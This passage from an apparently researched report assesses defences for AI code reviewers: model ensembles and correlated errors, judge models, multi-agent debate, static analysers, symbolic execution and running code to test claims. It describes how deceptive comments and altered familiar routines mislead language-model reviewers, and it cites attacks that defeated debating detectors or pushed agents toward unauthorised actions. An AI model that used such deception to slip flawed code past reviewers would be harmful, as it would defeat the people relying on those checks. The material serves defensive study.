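Real models also differ in accuracy. If three of them are right with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the majority is right with probability

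p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃.

The majority vote of the three models is more accurate than the best model alone only if the two weaker models' odds of being right, multiplied together, exceed the best model's odds. A model with accuracy p has odds of p/(1 − p). If the best model is 90% accurate, its odds are 9, so two weaker models with the same accuracy as each other would each need odds above 3, or more than 75% accuracy, for the vote to improve on its answer.

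### Three models and an altered routine

The accuracies that Bernstein and colleagues published for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash show what these formulas mean in practice. On the original programs the three models were right 90.8%, 84.3% and 92.2% of the time, and on programs with altered routines 8.9%, 17.1% and 24.1%. If their errors were independent, a majority would be right on 96.8% of the original programs. On the altered ones it would be right in only

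0.089 × 0.171 + 0.089 × 0.241 + 0.171 × 0.241 − 2 × 0.089 × 0.171 × 0.241 ≈ 7.1%

of cases, well below the 24.1% of Gemini alone. The chance that at least one model is right is much higher, at 1 − 0.911 × 0.829 × 0.759, or about 42.7%.

The published averages are not enough to work out how much the models' errors overlapped. The table therefore also gives the result for the largest overlap the accuracies allow, where the less accurate models are wrong whenever a more accurate one is.

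| | Original, independent | Original, overlapping | Altered, independent | Altered, overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 96.8% | 90.8% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| At least one right | 99.9% | 92.2% | 42.7% | 24.1% |
| All three right | 70.6% | 84.3% | 0.4% | 8.9% |
| Some right, some wrong | 29.3% | 7.9% | 42.3% | 15.2% |

With fully overlapping errors, the majority is only as good as the middle model. On the original programs, this removes the benefit of voting. On the altered programs, it raises the majority's accuracy, but not to the level of the best single model. No other pattern of errors would help much either, because a correct majority needs two correct answers and the three models together give only about 50 correct answers per 100 altered programs. The majority can therefore be right on at most about 25 of those programs.

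Condorcet's theorem covers only choices between two answers, but a program's output can be wrong in many ways. If the models gave different wrong answers, the right one might win with less than half the votes. That is unlikely here because the output of the unaltered routine is the one obvious wrong answer. Bernstein and colleagues kept an altered routine only if GPT-4o had predicted exactly that output. Voting would have the same problem in C, Rust and Go, where none of the three models was right on more than 36.4% of the altered programs.

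Disagreement between models proves that at least one answer is wrong and that somebody should check, but it is a poor sign of an attack. With independent errors, the models would split on 42.3% of the altered programs, about six times the share on which a majority would be right. But they would also split on 29.3% of the original programs and on 36.2% of those with an unaltered familiar routine. If one program in a hundred were manipulated, a split would raise the chance of manipulation from 1% to only about 1.4%.

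When all three models agree on an original program, they are right 99.8% of the time if their errors are independent. On an altered program, that falls to 0.6% if every model that overlooks the change gives the same wrong output. A team that sees only the three matching answers cannot tell whether the program was altered.

These figures are averages over ten routines and one task, so they illustrate how the rules behave and are not a forecast for any current ensemble.

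### Separately written programs with the same faults

Engineers tested the assumption of independence long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voter compares the outputs while the programs run. The method should be highly reliable if the versions fail on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from one specification and were not allowed to discuss the task. Each of the 27 versions had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million further cases and compared 241 output values per case with those of a reference program. Six versions never failed, and all but four were right in more than 99.9% of cases.

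From the failure rates of the individual versions, the two researchers calculated how often at least two should fail on the same case by chance. The probability is 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the chance that none fails and P₁ the chance that exactly one does. That gives about 126 cases in the million, but the experiment produced 1,255, including two on which eight versions failed together. The excess over the expected number is 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it.

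Some of the students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one student overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved versions from both universities, so shared teaching is unlikely to be the main cause. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that ordinary testing removes the unusual faults and leaves the common ones.

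Differences in difficulty are enough to produce correlated errors, even between programmers or models that have no influence on each other. Let θ be the chance that a model gets a particular case wrong, and suppose it is the same for two models. Averaged over all cases, the chance that both are wrong is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the rate that independence predicts, and the second is the variance in difficulty. If half the cases have an error rate of 5% and the other half 45%, the average is 25%. Independence predicts that both models will be wrong on 6.25% of cases, but the real figure is 10.25%. An attacker who adds a few very hard files to a collection of easy ones increases the variance, and therefore the correlation.

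Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and correct code. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. In the million further cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most often, the faulty programs calculated the circle that passes through three points, but the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them. As with the vowel test, the agents had used a familiar routine that was almost right.

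Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for a majority of three, and 68% of all possible trios never failed, compared with 56% of the individual programs. But over half of the 387 comes from a single bad program that failed 10,469 times, which two better programs easily outvote. Voting helped much less with shared faults. The worst trio failed 419 times, each time because at least two of its members failed on the same case.

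### Errors that language models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) is the largest study of the question in language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues took answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one hosted by Hugging Face and the other, called Helm, by Stanford. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong. This excludes the agreement that any two good models show because both are usually right.

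| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Chance here means picking at random among the wrong options. Models can easily agree more often than that, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. The comparison is still informative because an attacker also provides a tempting wrong option. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even after accounting for shared developers. A team that builds an ensemble from the most accurate models may therefore get less variety than it expects.

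The pattern also appears in newer work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority of the 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, although with 15 models some of those correct answers must be lucky guesses.

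Models may share errors because they have learned from much of the same public text and code. This would help explain why the routines chosen to mislead GPT-4o also misled Claude and Gemini. The file itself can also cause shared errors, because a deceptive comment in it could lead even models with nothing in common to make the same mistake.

Shared errors weaken a judge model as well. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the marking key for the others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated more accurate ones. In code review, a weak judge can therefore overrule a strong reviewer that has detected the altered line.

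Some judge models also approve too readily. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) cites work by Jain and colleagues in which judge models accepted 96% of correct outputs but rejected fewer than 25% of incorrect ones. Condorcet's condition fails for the incorrect outputs. If three such judges erred independently and each rejected 25% of incorrect outputs, a majority would reject about 16% of them. Letting any one judge veto an output would raise this to 58%, and about 88% of correct outputs would still pass.

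### Repeated runs, related models and different developers

The simplest ensemble asks one model the same question several times. The answers vary because the model picks its words partly at random, and for a given file these random choices are independent between runs. Condorcet's theorem therefore applies to each file separately, and with enough runs the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often. This corrects occasional mistakes, but if a file misleads the model in most runs, the vote discards the correct answers.

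Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much variety different ensembles provide. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest-style problems in five programming languages. They then combined the programs in threes and fives by majority vote and compared the improvement with what would be expected if the programs failed independently. Three programs from the same model achieved 27% of the expected improvement, and three from a mixture of models achieved 44%. Using five programs instead of three did not raise these shares, which were 24% and 44%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. The programs also failed together more often on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary inputs.

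The best evidence on related models comes from the Hugging Face leaderboard. Two models of average accuracy with different developers and different basic designs gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time when both were wrong. A shared developer added about 7 percentage points, and a shared design about 8. Using models from different developers therefore reduces the correlation, but most of it remains. The correlation can also be much higher, even between models from different companies. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option in 99.87% of the cases in which both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

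The repeat of the interceptor experiment supports the same conclusion. When both programs in a pair had failures, they failed on exactly the same cases in 65% of pairs from the same coding agent and 55% of pairs from different agents. Pairs that showed no tendency to fail together made up 12% of same-agent pairs and 32% of different-agent pairs.

Adding weaker models for variety can reduce accuracy. Agarwal cites an experiment in which repeated answers from one good model beat a mixture of models by 6.6%. Nogueira and colleagues found that their stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, whereas Kim and colleagues found that accurate models shared more errors. Nogueira's study looked at which tests a program fails, and Kim's at which wrong option a model picks. Neither had models review code for security, so a team would have to measure how much the errors of its own candidate models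 overlap.

### Ensembles that look for vulnerabilities

Studies that combine models for vulnerability detection report modest gains. Sun, Li and colleagues trained five open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and combined them in several ways. On the datasets with far more safe functions than vulnerable ones, only boosting improved the results. Boosting trains models one after another, giving more weight to the examples the previous model got wrong. Since most real code is safe, the results on unbalanced data matter more to a review team than the gains on balanced data.

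An ensemble can also get variety by showing its models different views of the code. *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble* (2026) gives one model the source text, another the syntax tree and a third a graph of the order in which statements can run. A two-out-of-three vote improved on the source-text model by about 2%, and a rule that flags a function if either the source-text model or both of the others flag it improved on it by about 5%. Syntax trees normally leave out comments, so this design might resist deceptive comments, though names and altered routines would remain in the trees.

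*MalTotal* (2026) found that no single model was consistently the best at detecting malicious packages across five programming languages. That is a reason to try several models, but it doesn't show that combining their answers would work better than choosing the best model for each language.

These results are little evidence about manipulated code, because Sun, Li and colleagues used standard collections of ordinary vulnerable functions, in which nobody had tried to mislead a model. The closest test of an ensemble under attack is in *ALIBI*, where the attacker defeated a detector made up of debating copies of GPT-4o. Copies of one model are the least varied ensemble possible, so models from different developers might do better. Cloudflare's seven models reacted quite differently to the same false comments, which suggests that a mixed ensemble would at least disagree more often about comments.

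### Debate between models

In a debate, several agents (models with assigned roles) read each other's reasoning and may change their verdicts. The advantage over voting is that one agent that notices the altered line can point it out to the rest. Agarwal cites experiments in which debate made answers more factual, but also one in which it made them less accurate.

Peng, Lin and colleagues (*Three Heads Are Better Than One*, 2026) built ReasonVul, a vulnerability detector in which three agents debate. One agent applies general security rules, another compares the code with known vulnerabilities, and the third imagines an attack and works backwards to the weakness that would allow it. They base this design on a comparison of three earlier tools that each used one of these methods and found largely different vulnerabilities. In a Linux driver for CD-ROM drives, for example, a large number could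 pass a limit check because it was converted to a smaller type. The tool that worked backwards from attacks accepted the check, while the tool that used general rules flagged the conversion.

Peng and colleagues tested ReasonVul on pairs of functions, one vulnerable and one repaired, and counted a pair as correct only if the detector judged both functions correctly. Guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs. ReasonVul succeeded on 40% in one collection, compared with about 22% for the best earlier system, and on 28.67% in another.

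The agents gave conflicting first verdicts in 542 cases, and debate led to the correct verdict in 389 of them (72%). Peng and colleagues say that a majority vote would have been right in only about 9%. That figure is hard to accept because, with two possible verdicts, the lone dissenter would have been right in about 91% of the cases, and siding with the dissenter would have beaten the debate. The study may have calculated the two figures differently.

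ReasonVul starts a debate only if its three agents' first verdicts differ, so there is no debate if a false claim in the file persuades all three. Making them debate anyway would give them no new information about the code, because they would all still be relying on the same file. More rounds of debate may not help either. In *MADBench* (2026), a set of security tests for debating agents, attacks were about equally successful after one, two or three rounds. In one test, debate gave some protection against a wrong answer but almost none against attempts to make the agents take an unauthorised action, which matters if the reviewers can run commands.

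Agarwal reports a case of false agreement from a month of searching for flaws in real software. Ten reviewing agents unanimously confirmed a vulnerability in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that supposedly let an attacker decrypt messages by observing how the software handled malformed ones. A single practical test showed that the vulnerability did not exist. In another project, the agents unanimously rejected a real flaw. Agarwal revived the finding, and it later received an official vulnerability number.

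The same project used critics from a different model family and showed them only a short summary, not the earlier arguments. They eliminated about five false findings that earlier stages had missed, roughly 3% of everything the process rejected. In one campaign, they found errors in 3 of 19 proposed repairs that reviewers from the original family had approved. This is a field report by one person who changed the procedure along the way, so it can't separate the effect of a different model from that of a fresh start. Either effect would be a reason to keep reviewers apart until each has given a verdict.

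### What a larger ensemble costs

Running n similarly priced models costs about n times as much as running one, but they can run in parallel, so the wait is only as long as the slowest model takes. Debate is slower because its rounds must run in sequence, and more expensive because each agent also has to read the others' arguments. Three agents that give a first verdict and then debate for two rounds make nine calls, and the later calls are longer. Using models from several developers also means sending the code to several companies, which a client or employer may forbid.

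False alarms can cost more than running the models. At the 14.3% rate under the any-flag rule, three models together flag about 143 of every 1,000 harmless files, while one model would flag 50. The number is lower if the models share errors, and falls to 50 if they all flag the same harmless files. But models that agree that closely on harmless files probably also agree on harmful ones, in which case the second and third models add expense but catch little more.

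## Static analysers and symbolic execution as a second reader

A second language model often repeats the first one's mistakes. A static analyser, a conventional program that examines code by fixed rules without running it, is less likely to repeat them because it works so differently. It discards comments before the analysis starts, and it follows a routine's actual instructions even when the routine looks familiar. But it misses some problems of its own, and an attacker can look for these by running the same tool privately.

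### How a static analyser reads code

This function sends a visitor to a website the document they asked for:

```
def show_document(request):
    name = request.args["file"]
    path = "/srv/docs/" + name
    return open(path).read()
```

The visitor chooses the name, and nothing stops them from choosing one that leads out of the documents folder to a private file. This flaw is called path traversal.

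The analyser first parses the code into a syntax tree, which shows, for example, that the second line assigns a value from the request to `name`. The tree normally leaves out comments, so a false assurance above the function makes no difference. Some tools match their rules directly against the tree, including Semgrep, which *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* describes as lightweight and pattern-based. A rule might match any call to `open` whose argument is not a fixed piece of text.

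Taint analysis goes further and follows the data. A source is a place where untrusted data enters the program, here `request.args`. A sink is an operation that is dangerous with untrusted data, here `open`. The analyser marks whatever comes from a source as tainted and carries the mark along, from the request to `name`, through the addition to `path`, and into `open`. The mark stops at a sanitiser, an operation that makes the data safe. Li, Dutta and Naik (2024), in *IRIS*, write the condition for an alert as

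∃ Path(s, t) such that no v on the path belongs to V_sanitiser,

where s is a source, t is a sink and V_sanitiser is the set of sanitisers. The example meets this condition, so the tool reports the call to `open` and the steps that lead to it.

Renaming the variables would not affect this alert, but some rules do depend on names. *Beware of the Unexpected* (2023) describes a rule in CodeQL, the analyser behind GitHub's code scanning, that looks for secrets in log files and recognises them by the names the programmer gave them.

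Familiar-pattern deception affects taint analysis less than it affects a model. Taint analysis usually treats both branches of a condition as possible, so it can still find a dangerous flow in one branch when a routine has misled a model into thinking the program takes the other. But an analyser would not report the missing "u" in the vowel test either, because no security rule lists the vowels.

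### What an alert proves

An alert proves that the code contains a route from a source to a sink under the tool's rules, but not that any input can take that route. Li and colleagues ran CodeQL on 120 real Java projects, which averaged about 300,000 lines of code and had one known vulnerability each. It found 27 of the 120 vulnerabilities, and on average 90% of the paths it reported in a project were unrelated to the known one. Some of those paths may be real but unrecorded flaws, so 90% is an upper limit on the false alarm rate.

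The absence of an alert proves less. An analyser usually does not examine the inside of library functions and relies on hand-written summaries of how they pass data along. It loses track of data in any function that has no summary, and it can also lose data that the program writes to a temporary file and reads back later. In one of the Java projects, the untrusted data never reached a sink and only determined whether the program shut down. *ARQ* (2026) adds that detecting most types of vulnerability in C and C++ requires reasoning about when a program releases memory or which pointers refer to the same place, which taint analysis does not capture.

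In *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, Cao, Ding and Xu (2026) had a language model make ordinary-looking changes to vulnerable JavaScript. CodeQL then stopped reporting 26.2% of 172 dangerous data flows that were still in the code. A clean scan after a change is therefore weak evidence that the change fixed the flaw.

### Giving the findings to a model

Thornton tested a way to combine a static analyser with a language model. The analyser scans the program first. The prompt then includes the rule that matched and the line it matched, and the model judges whether the finding is correct, so it can check a specific suspicion instead of searching the whole program. Four commercial models using this method found 96.9% of the flaws in programs with deceptive comments, the best result of the four defences in the study. They also found 27 of the 57 flaws missed earlier (47%), compared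 with 20 when they read each file twice. The method needs only one model call per file.

But the experiment does not show what happens when the scan finds nothing, because Thornton had confirmed that tools of this kind could detect all 100 flaws. In practice, scans would often miss a flaw, given that CodeQL found fewer than a quarter of those in the Java projects. The model would then have no hint, and a prompt that mentioned the clean scan might even make it less likely to report the flaw.

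The gain over the 92.5% without a defence also overstates what the analyser added. Comment flagging recovered no misses but still gained 2.6 points, apparently because its mix of programs was easier, so the analyser's findings probably added closer to two points than four. Thornton reports that DeepSeek Chat benefited most, gaining 7.6 points, and suggests that weaker models gain more from the hints. But DeepSeek's gain is measured from its score on programs without comments, while the other models' gains are measured from their scores on programs with deceptive comments. Measured the same way as the others, DeepSeek gained 3.6 points and GPT-5.2 gained the most, at 5.3.

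Scoring by expected words could also credit a model with a detection when it rejected the finding but copied the flaw's name from it. Every program was vulnerable, so a model that accepted every finding without reading the code would have scored very well.

The remaining misses may be more informative than the recovered ones. If the count of 57 is right, the model failed to report the flaw in 30 cases even though the prompt presumably contained a correct finding.

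### Who proposes and who decides

Thornton's defence uses the tool to flag possible flaws and the model to assess them. A team can also reverse the roles, so that the tool checks the model's claims, or run both separately and compare the results. The choice affects how much harm a misled model can do.

The main reason to let a model judge alerts is that so many of them are false. In *LLM-Driven SAST-Genius* (2025), a model cut Semgrep's false alarms from 225 to 20. *ZeroFalse* (2025) adds the data's route and information about the type of flaw to each CodeQL alert before the model judges it. But a model that can dismiss a false alert can also dismiss a correct one, and a deceptive comment near the flagged line might cause it to. The fall from 225 to 20 does not show how often correct alerts are dismissed, because it counts only false alarms. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) similarly criticises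 this kind of research in general for measuring how well the whole pipeline performs and not how the model treats correct and incorrect findings.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* compares its own system, EVIDENT, which dismisses an alert only with support from a static analyser, with systems that let GPT-5.5 decide. The GPT-5.5 systems had an overall accuracy 2.0 to 5.5 percentage points higher because they removed more false alarms, but they missed between 27.5% and 45.0% of the confirmed bugs. Dismissing an alert requires more evidence than confirming a bug, because a single run that triggers the error is enough to confirm the bug, while dismissing the alert is justified only if no possible run can trigger it.

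Li and colleagues' system, IRIS, uses a model both before and after the analyser. The model first labels possible sources and sinks among the functions that a project uses or offers to other programs. CodeQL then traces the paths between them, and the model reviews each path and dismisses those it classifies as harmless. With GPT-4, IRIS found 55 of the 120 vulnerabilities, 28 more than CodeQL alone. Much of the improvement came from functions missing from CodeQL's own lists. For instance, one such function in a Java library for scheduling tasks could run the text of an error message as code.

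IRIS still reported many false alarms. On average, 84.8% of its paths did not involve the known vulnerability, compared with 90.0% for CodeQL. When Li and colleagues examined 50 of its alarms by hand, they judged 27 to be potential points of attack, which would put the share of false alarms closer to 46%.

A misled model could do harm at either stage. If it overlooks a source or a sink, CodeQL has no path to trace. Replacing GPT-4's source labels with CodeQL's own reduced the number of vulnerabilities found from 55 to 24, and replacing the sink labels reduced it to 36. The model could also discard a correct alert by misjudging a path later. It reads text by the project's author at both stages, since the labelling prompt can include the project's README and documentation, and the later prompt includes the lines around the source and the sink. Li and colleagues did not test manipulated projects,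 so the size of the effect is unknown. A team could limit the damage by letting the model rank alerts but not delete them, although somebody would then have to review a long list.

Giving the model a narrower job also limits its influence. *Less Is More* (2026) contrasts IRIS, where the model only supplies labels, with QLCoder, where it writes entire CodeQL queries. QLCoder succeeded on 53.4% of the same Java collection, but it did worse when the model could compile and run queries without restriction. No controlled comparison has included any of these systems, so it is hard to tell how much detection a team loses by restricting the model.

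If the model and the analyser work separately, comments in the code cannot change the analyser's result. The team can then combine the two results under the any-flag rule, with the usual increase in false alarms. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes a compromise called LeanGuard. A parser lists candidate facts about the code, and the model may only add or remove items. A checker built on the theorem prover Lean 4 then tests whether those facts satisfy the safety requirements, and a final step weighs the checker's result against the model's verdict. LeanGuard had a higher F1 than the best competing system in all fifteen settings. For errors in which a program releases the same memory twice, recall rose from 0.21 to 0.41, so LeanGuard still missed more than half of them.

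### Checking the explanation

A tool can also check the reasons a model gives. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) had models fill in a structured record of where a program allocates, uses and releases memory. Their system, VERA, compares this record with the code, mostly by fixed rules, and looks for contradictions within the record.

In one example, an outdated comment led a model to claim that a function released memory. The program did use memory after releasing it, so the verdict was correct, but the error was on a different line. A second model that judged the written explanation was misled by the same comment. The structured record made the false assumption visible and showed that the model had left out the lines that actually released the memory.

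VERA checks the reasoning behind a verdict but does not establish whether the flaw exists. Hu and colleagues found that faulty reasoning was about as common behind correct verdicts as behind wrong ones. A failed check is therefore little evidence that the verdict is wrong, though it is a good reason not to base a repair on the explanation.

### Symbolic execution on a small function

Symbolic execution can show which of a program's branches are possible. It goes through the code with an unknown in place of each input and collects the conditions for every path. A solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions, then finds an example or proves that there is none. This function calculates a percentage discount:

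```
def discount(total):
    rate = 0
    if total > 100:
        rate = 20
    if total < 50:
        rate = rate + 90
    return rate
```

The two branches give four paths:

| Path condition | Solver's answer | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| total > 100 and total < 50 | Impossible | (110) |
| total > 100 and total ≥ 50 | Possible, e.g. 101 | 20 |
| total ≤ 100 and total < 50 | Possible, e.g. 49 | 90 |
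| total ≤ 100 and total ≥ 50 | Possible, e.g. 50 | 0 |

Suppose a model recognises an ordinary volume discount and claims that the rate never exceeds 20%. To test this, the symbolic execution tool adds the condition rate > 20 to each path, and the solver finds an input, 49, that satisfies it. This is a witness input, since anyone can run the function with it and see a 90% discount.

Suppose an analyser warns that the discount could reach 110%. Only the path in the top row gives that result, and no total can be both above 100 and below 50, as that path requires. The solver therefore proves the warning false for every possible total, which a few test runs could not do.

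Symbolic execution needs a precise claim to test. A solver won't find the missing "u" in the vowel test unless somebody states which letters should count as vowels. If a misled model describes the function as a complete vowel test, that description is the claim, and the solver can refute it with the letter "u".

### When a model writes the solver's question

*Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis* (2025) presents LLM4PFA, a system that checks a static analyser's alerts using a language model and the solver Z3. For each function along a reported path, the model works out the conditions for following the path and translates them into a Z3 query. If Z3 finds that the conditions in any one function cannot all hold, the system treats the path as impossible.

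Having a model write the conditions for Z3 to check is more reliable than asking the model for its opinion of the alert, but Z3's proof covers only the conditions in the query. If the model overlooks a changed comparison sign and writes down the usual one, the query no longer matches the code, and Z3's result may not hold for the code. Ordinary symbolic execution avoids this error because a conventional program derives the conditions from the code.

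EVIDENT gives the model a smaller part in the decision. The model selects the relevant code and writes a harness, a small program that sets up the conditions under which that code runs. The analyser Frama-C/Eva then examines the code under those conditions. It is sound, meaning that if it rules out an error, the error cannot occur in any run the harness allows. The harness is the weak point, because if the model left out a possible input, the analyser would miss any bug that depends on it. In the study, EVIDENT found the overlooked bug in the Android driver.

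### Too many paths, and missing code

Each independent branch doubles the number of paths, so a function with n of them in a row can have 2ⁿ paths. Twenty branches give about a million paths and thirty give about a billion, which would take more than twelve days to explore at a thousand paths a second. Real conditions often depend on each other, which rules out some paths. In the discount function, for example, only three of the four paths are possible. The number still grows too fast for large programs.

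Loops make this worse. If the input determines how often a loop repeats, each possible number of repetitions is a separate path, and there may be no upper limit. Tools usually stop after a fixed number, so a clean result covers only the repetitions they tried.

Calls to other software cause a different problem, since the tool may not have the code that produces the result. It can assume that any result is possible, which leads to false alarms, or use a hand-written description of what the software does, which may be wrong. The same applies when a file arrives without the libraries it needs.

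Faster computers would help with some of this, but there is also a limit in principle. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine for every other program whether it will eventually stop. The same limit applies to many questions about what a program does. For example, if someone adds a line that deletes a file to the end of a program that deletes none, the new program deletes a file only if the original part finishes. A tool that could always tell whether a program deletes a file could therefore also solve Turing's problem.

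This result, known as undecidability, rules out a tool that always stops and always gives the right answer. A tool can still be right about most of the programs people write, especially if it is allowed to answer "unknown" or raise some false alarms. A language model is also a program and has the same limit, so undecidability is not a reason to use one instead.

### The argument from lost speed

Bernstein and colleagues accept that symbolic execution, or running the code, can reveal what an altered routine does. They object that these methods give up the speed and convenience for which people use models, and that a team that checked every answer this way would be back to conventional program analysis. They also expect attackers to develop deceptive patterns that spread across several parts of a program and are harder for symbolic tools to detect. Their experiments don't measure how well either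 method would work, because they assume a defender who uses neither.

The objection is weaker for ordinary static analysers, which can scan a file before the model reads it. But even these need some setup. Li and colleagues had to build each Java project before CodeQL could analyse it. They found 265 vulnerabilities with known fixes but could build the projects for only 149, even with a script that tried different versions of the build tools.

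Symbolic execution is slow, so it is best to check only the claims that decide the verdict. If a model calls a file safe because a certain branch never runs, the solver can check that branch without analysing the rest of the file. Suppose a model takes two seconds per file and a solver takes ten minutes per claim. The model would process 1,000 files in about half an hour. Checking one claim in every file would add nearly a week of computing time, while checking one claim in 3% of the files would add five hours.

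Choosing the 3% is difficult. A model that has overlooked a harmful branch is unlikely to list claims about it as important, so the model should not make the choice alone. A fixed rule is safer, such as requiring a check whenever a model approves a file that contains code for sending data over the network or starting another program. If the solver runs out of time, the claim is still unproven and the file needs another kind of check.

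## Running the code to test a claim

When a solver times out, a team can still run the code and watch what it does. An execution check is a run that tests one specific claim about the code's behaviour. False comments don't affect the result, and neither does a routine's resemblance to a familiar one. But a run only shows what happens with one input in one environment, and the model that made the claim may also choose both.

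### From a claim to a test

This function returns a document from a shared folder:

```
def read_document(name):
    base = "/srv/docs"
    path = os.path.normpath(os.path.join(base, name))
    if not path.startswith(base):
        raise PermissionError("outside the folder")
    return open(path).read()
```

The third line joins the requested name to the folder and works out the resulting path, treating each ".." as a step up one folder. The next two lines reject any path that doesn't start with `/srv/docs`. Suppose a model reads the function and reports that it only allows access to files inside that folder.

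The team first needs a prediction that could turn out to be false. "The function is secure" is too vague, but "no value of `name` makes the function try to open a file outside `/srv/docs`" is precise enough, since one such attempt would refute it. *MobileCybench* (2026), a set of security tests for 13 Android apps, applies the same principle. Each of its 495 probes checks a security property of an app, and an AI agent succeeds if it makes the app violate one of these properties. Because a probe doesn't describe a particular flaw, it can reveal previously unknown ones. Building and running the tests turned up 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities.

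Next, the team builds the program. For Python this mostly means installing the right versions of the libraries it uses, and for C it means compiling the source. The team also needs a harness to call the function with test inputs. It should create files both inside and outside the folder. If no files exist outside the folder, a forbidden request fails with "file not found", which is easy to mistake for a refusal.

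Testers run the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't damage anything important, and record what it does. For this function, a log of every file the process tries to open is enough. In C and C++, reading past the end of a block of memory may have no visible effect, so testers compile the program with a sanitizer. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a sanitizer adds checks around risky operations and deliberately crashes the program, with an error report, when a check fails. Each sanitizer detects only certain kinds of error, so a run with the wrong one can miss a bug.

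Finally, the team compares the log with the prediction:

| Requested name | Resulting path | What the function does |
|---|---|---|
| `may.txt` | `/srv/docs/may.txt` | Opens the file |
| `/etc/passwd` | `/etc/passwd` | Refuses |
| `../../etc/passwd` | `/etc/passwd` | Refuses |
| `../docs-private/pay.txt` | `/srv/docs-private/pay.txt` | Opens the file |

The last request shows that the prediction is wrong. It leads to a neighbouring folder but passes the check because that folder's path begins with the same nine characters as the permitted one. The check looks like a standard safeguard and stops the usual attempts to get around it, so a model could easily overlook the error, much as models overlooked the missing letter in the vowel test.

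### What one run can settle

The name in the last row is a witness input for the flaw. How much a run settles depends on the form of the claim:

| Claim | What running the code can show |
|---|---|
| This input opens a file outside the folder | Whether the claim is true, in the environment tested |
| Some input opens a file outside the folder | That the claim is true, if a run produces an example |
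| No input opens a file outside the folder | That the claim is false, if a run produces an example |

In Agarwal's project, ten agents confirmed a flaw in OpenSSL, but one practical test was enough to refute their claim because they had described a specific attack and it didn't work. The test could not have shown that OpenSSL was free of similar flaws.

A witness input may work in the harness but not in the full program. If the rest of the program only passes names from a fixed list to `read_document`, no visitor can send the harmful name. An input may also trigger a different flaw from the one in question. Wang and colleagues asked AI agents to trigger known vulnerabilities, and 759 of the resulting inputs crashed the repaired version of the program, either because they triggered another flaw or because the repair was incomplete. The team confirmed 18 incomplete repairs and nine previously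 unreported flaws.

Clean runs don't add up to a proof unless they cover every possible input. Suppose a program has a harmful branch that runs only when a 32-bit number in the input has one particular value. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. The chance that n random inputs include the right one is

1 − (1 − 2⁻³²)ⁿ,

which is about 0.02% for a million inputs. An even chance of reaching the branch takes about 3 billion inputs, or three and a half days at 10,000 runs a second. If the branch depends on a 64-bit value instead, an even chance takes about 40 million years.

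Random testing supports a weaker conclusion. If p is the share of inputs that trigger the behaviour, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After a million clean runs, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about three inputs in a million trigger it. This is useful for accidental errors if the test inputs resemble those of real users. It offers little protection against an attacker, who knows the triggering value and needs to send it only once. Even accidental errors can survive a short test, as they did in most of the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

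Some functions have so few possible inputs that a team can try them all. The vowel test needs 52 runs to cover every English letter in both cases. A function whose only input is a 32-bit number needs 4.3 billion runs, which take a little over an hour at a million calls a second. If every run is clean, the harmful behaviour is absent from that build, unless the result also depends on something else, such as the date or the contents of a file.

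### Finding better inputs than random ones

Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which parts of the code each input reaches. When an input reaches a new part, the fuzzer saves it and makes slightly altered copies, some of which may reach more new parts.

This can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose the program from the previous example compares the 32-bit value one byte at a time and stops at the first mismatch. A random input has one chance in 4.3 billion of matching all four bytes. But each new match leads to a new part of the code, so the fuzzer saves that input and builds on it. If each attempt sets one of the four bytes, chosen at random, to a random value, the fuzzer needs about 1,024 attempts for each match and about 4,096 in total.

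If the program compares all four bytes in a single step, a fuzzer can't build on a partly correct guess. Some fuzzers deal with this by recording the values the program compares with its input and then trying them. That doesn't work if the program encrypts or otherwise transforms the input before the comparison.

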